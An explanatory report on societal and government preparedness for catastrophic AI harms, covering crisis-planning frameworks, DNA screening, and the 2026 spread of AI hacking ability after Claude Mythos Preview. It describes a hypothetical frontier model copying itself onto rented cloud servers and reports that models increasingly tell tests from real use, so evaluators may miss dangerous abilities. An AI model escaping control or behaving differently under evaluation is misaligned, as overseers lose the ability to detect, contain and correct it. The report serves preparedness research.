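# Whether society is prepared for harms from advanced AI, and whether it can change course in time

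## What being prepared and changing course mean

Researchers, officials and company leaders disagree about whether society could cope with large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and about whether companies and governments would change course in time to prevent it. Miles Brundage took the pessimistic view when he left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the world was not ready either. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brundage had led the company's AGI Readiness team, which studied what OpenAI and everyone else would need before AGI arrived. Meyer reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) that OpenAI disbanded the team as he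 left.

Brundage did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute any of this. He distinguished it from whether the company and the world were on track to be ready at the time that mattered. A town with half a flood wall in June is unready for a flood, but it is on track if the builders will finish before the autumn rains. Judging whether preparations are on track requires estimating how fast people are closing the gaps and how fast the danger is coming, and people who agree about every present gap can still disagree about both. Brundage thought the gaps were large enough to occupy the rest of a career in AI policy.

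In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, raised a broader doubt in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether social, political and technological systems had the maturity to use it. He had in mind AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. He thought it might be one or two years away, but allowed that it might be much further off, and he called the odds good if people act decisively and carefully. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was also worried that "no one is prepared", as he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

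People inside these companies see new models before anyone else does, but they also profit when their product sounds powerful. One reason Brundage gave for leaving was that outsiders often dismiss such claims as hype when industry makes them. Whoever makes it, a general statement that society is unready is not evidence about any particular hospital, power grid or ministry. To test it, we have to specify what people should be ready for, and by when.

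### Ready for what

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. A model stops being a frontier model when more capable ones appear, but it can still do whatever harm it could do before.

Catastrophic harm means death or destruction on a scale that ordinary emergency services cannot absorb. Most of the argument concerns misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on all three with guidance from more than 100 experts. The evidence is firmest for cyberattacks. Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For biological weapons, the worry is that a model could guide a novice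 through work that used to need an expert. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. It remains hard to tell how much material obstacles still hold novices back.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as a situation in which nobody controls the system or has a clear way to regain control. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the ability to cause this. They also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so testers might miss a dangerous ability before release.

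Readiness, or preparedness, is the ability to avoid, withstand and repair a particular harm at the time it arrives. A hospital with offline copies of its records is readier for a cyberattack, but not for an engineered virus. Resilience is more general. It is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, including unforeseen ones. In the scheme that Bengio and colleagues use, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA help society resist a biological attack, contact tracing and quarantine help it absorb the attack, stockpiled vaccines help it recover, and stronger international rules afterwards help it adapt. Weakness in one system can undermine strength in another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

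Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to a cyberattack are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, there is little evidence of how well they work when AI is the cause. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the defences would fail, but it also leaves anyone who calls society ready guessing.

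Repairing the old system can also get in the way of building a better one. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) distinguishes the capacity to cope with a disruption, to adapt over the longer term, and to transform the system. It notes that coping is in tension with the other two because it preserves what exists. For example, a bank that restores the same vulnerable software after every attack is coping well but doing little to adapt.

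Course correction means that people change how they build, release or govern AI because of its risks, and early enough to reduce them. It can be as drastic as a pause, meaning a halt to training or releasing models above some level of capability, or as modest as the safeguards of 2025. A company that delays a model because its chips arrived late has not corrected course, since risk was not the reason for the delay. A government that bans a model after anyone can download it has acted too late for that model. Race dynamics, the pressure to cut safety effort because rivals may not wait, discourage any correction that causes delay.

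### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives readiness a usable structure by dividing the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has a wider impact. Companies and governments can act on the first two steps by limiting what developers build or who gets access to it. The paper concentrates on adaptation, which means taking the capability and its spread as given and reducing the damage. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and living with a warmer climate. Adaptation gets about 27% of climate finance, according to an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development cited in the paper.

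Much of their case rests on falling costs. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took at least $4.6 million of computing to train. Two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Rules that bind only a handful of large companies therefore cover a shrinking share of dangerous models, while rules that bind everyone would require officials to supervise small firms and, in the end, individuals. Limits on capability also take away good uses, since a model that knows no virology is less help to medical students as well as to terrorists.

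Society can adapt to a dangerous use of AI at different points. Avoidance makes the use harder or more costly. Defence lowers the chance of success when someone attempts it anyway. Remedy limits the harm after an attempt succeeds.

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages written for particular victims. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages in bulk to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when someone falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which uses them to copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses, and more people die as a result.

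The company can avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the state can help by making punishment credible enough to deter it. The company can defend against the attack by training staff to spot such messages, installing software that flags them, and restricting its most sensitive files to a very few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what it bought. This takes as much foresight as the other measures, because the false documents have to be there before the break-in. The government can also give engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, since using the documents often requires the unwritten knowledge of people like them. None of these measures depends on knowing which model the criminal used, so they work just as well against an open-weight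 model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

The scheme is less reassuring for loss of control. As remedies, Bernardi and colleagues suggest shared reporting of incidents and government agencies that remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, somewhat as antitrust agencies act against companies. Both assume that the government is still in control. If people have lost control permanently, no remedy remains, so society has to rely on avoidance and defence beforehand. Bernardi and colleagues present their lists to help people think of measures and make no claim about how well each would work.

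Because threats change, Bernardi and colleagues add a three-step cycle. People first identify, forecast and assess the risks. They then look for possible responses and assess those. Finally, they implement the responses they have chosen and measure the results, which brings them back to assessing the remaining risk. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep this cycle going, which is narrower than the sense above. In an early example of the cycle, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work to harden infrastructure before AI that finds software vulnerabilities had spread widely. The cycle can also stall, as it did with smoking, where measures took decades to put into effect even after people widely understood the harm.

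### The Collingridge dilemma

Decades of delay over tobacco led to many deaths, but cigarettes stayed much the same while governments decided what to do, whereas AI keeps changing. The British technology scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980, in *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can still steer a technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow", in the passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). By then companies have invested in the technology, and customers and other systems depend on it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may entrench rules that do not work, and officials who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

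Rapid AI progress makes it harder both to prepare for harms and to change course. Suppose researchers need two years to establish how a model affects its users, and a legislature needs another year to respond. If a new generation of models appears every few months, the evidence describes models that most people have stopped using, and the law takes effect several generations late. Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before them, and dates the change to April 2024. Society is also coming to depend on AI quickly. People have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. Shen (2026) adds that AI is opaque and spreads across many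 sectors at once, which makes its effects harder to foresee and its failures more likely to cascade.

However, a developer that replaces its models every few months gets many chances to change them, unlike the builder of a dam. This helps while the model runs on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and Genus and Stirling complain that people cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with his answer to it. He wanted people to make decisions they could easily correct after discovering a mistake, instead of trying to predict harms. That meant keeping several technical options open, limiting how entrenched any one of them becomes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres, looks like what he advised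 against. Yet many small developers would be harder to oversee, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, so his preference for small units does not apply straightforwardly to AI. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security, also objects that anyone who relies on reversing decisions later may find that it is too late. Collingridge's advice seems sound for harms that people can repair, but it gives little help with an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, because the mistake that should prompt the correction may be the catastrophe itself.

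### How to judge a warning

This is why warnings matter so much in the argument over AI, because they are meant to make people act before the evidence is complete. Whether a warning came true is a poor test of it, since people who heed it may prevent the harm. A warning that proves wrong for this reason is self-defeating. Four other questions are more informative.

1. What did the warning ask, and of whom?
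2. What did those people then do?
3. Would they have done it anyway?
4. What side effects did the warning have?

Some warnings fail at the outset because they contain no specific request. Doubt about the maturity of political systems, for example, gives a minister nothing to act on. By contrast, Brundage's farewell post also included a request that the US Congress robustly fund the country's AI Safety Institute, and anyone can check whether Congress did. What people did in response matters more than what they said, since a government can praise a warning and change nothing.

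The hardest thing to find out is usually what would have happened anyway. British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns and partly because pedestrians grew more careful, so a campaigner who took credit for the whole decline would be overstating the campaign's effect. Similarly, if a company adds a safeguard after an open letter, crediting the letter would overstate its effect if the company's engineers had already planned the change.

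Amodei argues that some of the loudest warnings about AI in 2023 and 2024 used quasi-religious language and called for extreme measures without evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and polarised the subject politically, and that by 2025 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. He may be right, but he offers this largely as an impression, and commercial interest or a change of government in Washington could have caused the same shift.

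Warnings about smoking were true but useless for decades. A false warning can still be useful if it leads people to take precautions that protect them from something else. For example, suppose an expert tells hospitals to expect a devastating AI-run cyberattack within the year, and they make offline backups of their records. The attack never comes, but two years later a criminal gang that doesn't use AI locks the hospitals' computers and demands a ransom. The staff restore everything from the backups without paying.

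## Government plans for an AI emergency

If a serious AI incident occurred, a government would have to notice it, decide who is in charge, contain it, keep essential services running and repair the damage. Governments already do all this after floods and epidemics, with mixed success. AI adds other difficulties: a private company may hold the best evidence, the harm may cross several borders within hours, and officials may have no legal power to switch anything off.

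*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the machines down. They can answer these questions, or discover that they can't, without estimating how likely the event is.

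Existing arrangements mostly do not cover the government's own response. Many frontier developers have promised to take specified measures once a model passes some level of dangerous ability, and laws in the European Union and California require them to report serious incidents. Both depend on a government that can respond. A report that a model has escaped, for example, helps only if the official who receives it can find out what happened and has the means to stop it.

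### Where AI appears in existing plans

Britain plans for emergencies using its National Risk Register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. The National Security Risk Assessment behind it leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead and any that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. Officials also class AI as a chronic risk, meaning a lasting pressure that makes other problems worse, so they do not treat it as an acute emergency such as a flood. A novel AI disaster can therefore be left off the register simply because nobody can quantify it.

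The Cabinet Office also runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which examines what the government could do in a crisis. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team tried to find fault with it. Mengesha and colleagues, drawing on work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, say the assessment is the only way Britain is currently preparing for an acute AI crisis. They add that no department is responsible for working out what an AI response would require across government. The centre's own proposals, published in September 2025, cover AI security incidents in depth but don't address other kinds of AI danger.

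China's written plans go further. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are concerned about catastrophes, not just faulty software. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

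The listing ties AI to the emergency system that Chinese officials have used for disasters, accidents and epidemics for about two decades. Under Chinese law, officials handle an emergency in four phases. They try to prevent it and prepare for it, watch for early signs, respond and rescue people, and then rebuild. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the same phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advise companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically in real time.

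Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparation for AI emergencies underdeveloped. Current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and the guidelines address AI service providers more than the ministries that might have to take over from them. Zhang and colleagues want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model becomes dangerously capable. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. Their proposal may well prevent some emergencies, but it would give a ministry little help in responding to one.

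### Planning without a forecast

Ranked lists of risks are a poor way to prepare for surprises. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as many did with Covid-19. AI could produce similar surprises. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Mengesha and colleagues respond to such uncertainty by asking what a government should be able to do across many different crises, rather than relying on a forecast. American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already work this way.

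The method begins with a library of scenarios covering loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power in a few hands. For each class, Mengesha and colleagues choose three either-or questions and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, the questions are whether few or many people hold the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place, meaning that AI systems have built more capable ones. If several scenarios fit a combination, they keep the most severe. The grid keeps planners from repeating similar scenarios. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities toward terrorism.

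A list of 65 things that a government might have to do comes next. Each entry pairs an action with a target. For example, to "contain" a model's "deployment" means to stop people from using it.

Raters take each capability through each scenario and answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does this scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government put it into effect in time without special preparation?
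- Would the response fail without it?

They also score its effect on the crisis and its harmful side effects from one to three, giving their reasons before the scores. Because timing matters so much, they divide the scenario into moments. They then look for the earliest moment when the need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could still reach its target.

In the case of the escaped model, a rater might assess the government's power to make a cloud company shut down its machines. Before anyone notices the copy, the power is already needed but no official knows to use it, so the rater moves on to the next moment. Once the developer reports the escape, an order could stop the model if officials know which company to call and have a law to cite. A day later, copies may be running with a dozen companies in several countries, and the same order would achieve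 much less. If the government would first have to pass a law, it has to prepare this power before an emergency.

The last step turns the ratings into priorities by counting scenarios, without using probabilities. A cautious government might want "no-regret" capabilities, which help in many futures and rarely backfire. A capability's no-regret score is the number of scenarios in which it applies, its effect is rated at least 2 and its side effects are rated at most 2. A government that worries mainly about the worst cases would instead count the existential scenarios in which the capability has no substitute and its effect is rated at least 2.

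So far this is a pilot. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and describe the numbers as illustrative. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62%, followed by concentration of power, at 57%. It was 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could handle part of the response. This ordering makes sense because governments have had health ministries and cybersecurity centres for years but have little practice at regaining control of software that resists.

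Coordination ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. A government could name a lead agency for each type of crisis and check its contacts with AI developers and allied regulators, at little cost and without settling any argument about probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the think tank Chatham House showing that people built these networks during the emergency in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the Covid-19 pandemic. But coordination rarely ends a crisis by itself. By Mengesha and colleagues' count, mobilising institutions could stop the chain of events in 4% of scenarios, and containing a model's deployment could do so in 32%.

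A more worrying result is that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, which implies that a government with only 11 of those 12 would do no better than one with none. This may be too pessimistic, because the yes-or-no rating counts a capability as indispensable if the raters can think of no realistic substitute, and people sometimes find one in a real emergency. The pilot may also err in the other direction, because it assumes a generally competent government, and some governments would have trouble providing even the capabilities it treats as easy to improvise.

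### What 24 countries have in place

The pilot describes what governments would need. The broadest comparison of what they already have is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and staff of Chinese institutions wrote the report with contributors from many countries. The report examines 24 countries, including the United States, China and Ethiopia, on 22 indicators, using laws, official notices and other public records up to the end of August 2026. Each indicator has five grades, and the top two count as "relatively stable arrangements".

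| What a country should be able to do | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Monitor AI risks and update its assessments | about two-thirds |
| Respond to incidents, restore systems and review what happened | around 40% |
| Exchange warnings and hold exercises with other countries | under 30% |
| Collect and share reports of incidents and near misses | around a quarter |
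| Control deployment, including by suspending a system | around a fifth |

More of these governments can monitor for problems than can respond to them. The criteria are also fairly lenient. To reach the second-highest grade for emergency response, a country needs a plan or procedure that covers AI, and it must have practised on an AI scenario or handled a real AI incident since 2024. It also needs at least one of coordination between agencies, a review or improvement after an incident, or a record that it restored a system or checked its repairs. A country can therefore reach this grade without ever holding an exercise or reviewing its mistakes. Around 60% of the countries still did not reach it.

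The cross-border criterion is stricter. A country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and must either have an agreement to share information on AI risks or have issued a joint notice with foreign agencies. At most seven of the 24 countries met it. Cross-border preparation matters because an escaped model, a jailbreak or a flaw in a widely used AI agent would affect many countries at once.

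High-income countries were better prepared overall than the rest. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, were about equally prepared, though three countries are too few to represent the poorer half of the world. The World Internet Conference does not rank countries or give them overall scores. It also warns that a country may have arrangements for which no evidence was found. Governments keep many security plans secret, so some countries may be better prepared than they appear, while others may have plans that would fail when first used.

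Exercises are meant to reveal the difference. In a tabletop exercise, a small group works through an emergency on paper under time pressure. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes how instructors give every team the same prompts, and each team works out a response and reports it aloud or through software. This is much less demanding than a technical drill on simulated networks, and it suits managers who don't write code. In the escaped-model case, a tabletop exercise would quickly show whether two agencies each expect the other to take charge, but not whether anyone could trace the copies.

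The wider indicators require only a record that an exercise took place. The participants' performance does not affect the grade, and a country need not publish what went wrong. Public health offers a fuller model. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, a simulated outbreak in which countries practised sharing information, moving staff and coordinating across borders. An AI version could start with a call from one developer at midnight and track how the message passes from country to country.

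### Essential services

To stop an AI system that nobody controls, a government might have to shut down data networks or even the power supply, which would itself do great harm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders will hesitate to do this unless they believe the country can survive it. Food and medicine stockpiles and backup power would therefore make a shutdown easier to order as well as less deadly.

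Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher writes that no state has acted on their findings. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this sort of resilience, and the public can't tell whether its plans would work if infrastructure failed nationwide. Gruetzemacher is sceptical, judging by the government's plans for its own continuity after a disaster, but this is an argument from analogy, and secret plans might be better than outsiders suppose. The dependence on infrastructure is easier to see, since a cold country that loses its natural gas in midwinter has very little time to improvise.

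In July 2024, a smaller emergency stopped many services at once when the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update. In Australia, it disrupted banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications, and caused losses of more than A$1 billion. The outage was accidental, and its cause was known almost immediately. An attacker who kept changing methods would be harder to deal with, because each repair might last only until the next attack.

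Gruetzemacher thinks resilience is politically easier to achieve than slowing AI development, and that work on it could begin immediately. Food stockpiles and backup generators would also help in storms and wars. But someone has to pay for the spare capacity in years without an emergency.

### Screening orders for DNA

Almost every discussion of how to prepare for biological attacks mentions screening DNA orders. Laboratories can order DNA from commercial suppliers, who make it to the customer's specification. A supplier that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works whether the customer got advice from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, so it doesn't depend on any AI company's safeguards.

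Coverage is uneven. Many of the large suppliers screen voluntarily through an industry consortium, but companies outside it may not. Careful suppliers pay for the screening and occasionally lose a customer over it, which gives their competitors a reason to be less careful.

The law is also uneven. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* cites a 2021 assessment that found Australia had no requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that institutions with federal research money should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen it. This would not cover privately funded buyers. Gruetzemacher counted the plan among several recent American efforts on biological risks, and found it unclear whether any had enough political support to become policy.

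Screening software that looks for resemblance to known threats may also miss harmful sequences that look unfamiliar, and AI tools for designing proteins make such sequences easier to produce. AI can also help find what the software misses so that its makers can update it, though updates only help at suppliers that screen their orders. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* suggests that Australia could pilot such updates.

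How much this matters depends on what other obstacles an attacker faces. Hong and colleagues tested one that might hold attackers back, practical laboratory skill, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. This is better evidence than a written test, because a model can explain a procedure perfectly to someone who still carries it out badly.

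The result is reassuring about the models and novices tested. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and it is weak evidence about people who already have some training. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. Screening adds another barrier even if practical skill remains one, and it will matter more if better models reduce the skill an attacker needs. In that case, a government that waited for proof would be trying to get every supplier to comply after the danger had grown.

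### Whether anyone can measure readiness

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes three groups of indicators for assessing a government's overall preparedness. Vulnerability indicators cover background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as crowded hospitals or heavy reliance on online services. Coping indicators include emergency teams and stocks of medicine, and adaptation indicators include DNA screening and the training of security staff. Assessors can use statistics, expert opinion or questionnaires, and report the results as scores or labels.

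A test of the framework on Australia covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. It left out loss of control because nobody had yet defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it. The test recorded 2.5 hospital beds for every 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in rich countries. In a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two had trained their staff for chemical or biological emergencies in the previous year. Some entries rested on even weaker evidence, such as a B-minus that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave to a national response plan.

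International rankings made Australia's preparedness harder to judge. One index placed the country in its top tier for cybersecurity, as a role model for others, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. Australia also ranked second for its oversight of hazardous research, with a score of 50%, although it did not require suppliers to screen DNA. A high rank can simply mean that other countries are doing worse. The framework had an acknowledged limitation: it had no baseline, so it could not show whether Australia was ready. It could only identify likely improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practice in government.

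In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics, placing the United States first and Britain second. Within months, both suffered heavy death tolls from Covid-19. The index had rated no country fully prepared, and its scores for laboratories and disease surveillance may have been accurate. But laboratories help only if officials use them quickly, and the index could not show whether leaders would follow scientific advice or whether the public would trust those leaders.

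Britain's experience with pandemics is especially instructive because the country had a plan and had rehearsed it. In 2016 the government held Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic that exposed serious weaknesses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had failed to act fully on the lessons of its exercises. Yet in 2019 Britain had a pandemic plan, an exercise and coordination between agencies, so its arrangements would have been relatively stable by the World Internet Conference's criteria.

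The indicators are still useful. A country with no emergency plan and no incident reports will almost certainly do worse than one that has them, so a low score is a fair warning, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a country is prepared. It would be stronger evidence if it depended on performance, such as how many minutes an agency took to reach the right person at a cloud company, or whether a hospital could restore its records from backups on an ordinary day. An assessor would also need to return a year later to check whether anyone had fixed what went wrong.

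### How much time there is

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls incident response and resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, and finds gaps in putting them into practice. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that most resilience measures remain untested. They add that systematic data on how often and how badly AI causes harm are still limited for most risks. A ministry preparing for AI attacks has much less evidence to plan from than a health ministry, which can size its stockpiles from past epidemics.

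There is more disagreement about whether there is time to close the gaps. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a growing difference between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call for reform of institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

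The argument is persuasive for many of AI's ordinary effects. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to buy the system, train its doctors and settle who is liable for mistakes. These steps take time, which gives regulators a chance to see problems in a few hospitals before every hospital has them. Governments also get time to write plans and run exercises, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want them to.

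Deliberate harm can arrive faster, because a criminal group does not have to retrain a workforce or consult a regulator before it uses a new model. The hospital it attacks, however, may need months to replace old software. Organisational slowness then offers no protection, because it delays defenders more than attackers. Cybersecurity already has this problem. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes work over the coming months on the threats that followed Anthropic's model Mythos as crucial preparation for the next generations of AI cyberthreats. A pathogen, once released, would spread whether or not institutions were ready.

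Still, people who expect slow change and people who expect fast change have reason to want much the same preparations. The former can support them because there is time to do them well, and the latter because there will be no time later. They disagree about what would happen if the preparations fell behind. People who expect slow change think governments could learn from early failures and improve. If change is fast, as the others expect, a government without a lead agency, legal powers or working backups would have to choose between acting blindly and waiting, and it might have only a few hours to decide.

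## Software defence after Claude Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity has already faced a real emergency of the kind that planners rehearse. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or disrupt it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had existed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

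Outsiders saw something similar. That April, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has measured, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

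Anthropic initially limited access to Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these new organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

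The plan combined the two approaches that Bernardi and colleagues distinguish, since it limited who had the capability and used the delay to adapt. For it to work, defenders had to find flaws and write fixes (patches), and everyone running the software had to install them, all before attackers got a comparable model.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic expected rivals to take longer to catch up than OpenAI did. In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In early June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. By late June, OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's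 AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Open-weight models matter more to defenders because their developers can't monitor users or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed on hacking tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

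In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was a course correction, but a very short one. A month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and judged GLM-5.3's safeguards too weak to prevent misuse. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the research group Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag than the Anthropic account implies. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier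 by six to seven months on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

The next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed most of the doubt. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released it on 23 October and made its weights public on 4 November. AISI tested it on three new cyber ranges (simulated company networks) with stronger defences than its earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the model matched what Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done in June, although neither completed the hardest range. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. Defenders therefore had about five months between the closed model and a downloadable equivalent.

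Moonshot had tried to make its model less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to the model's general ability to write and reason about code. If Kimi's skill has the same origin, a developer can't remove much more of it without making the model worse at ordinary programming, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

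The improvement was also very quick. In July, a study had found Kimi K3 far behind its American rivals at hacking, with an overall score of 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Xinmei Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That result was out of date about three months later, so a hospital could not have relied on it for long.

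### The race in months

By the most recent measurement, open-weight models are less far behind closed models in general ability than in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days, or about three months. Several other leading open-weight releases since 2024 had been two to six months behind.

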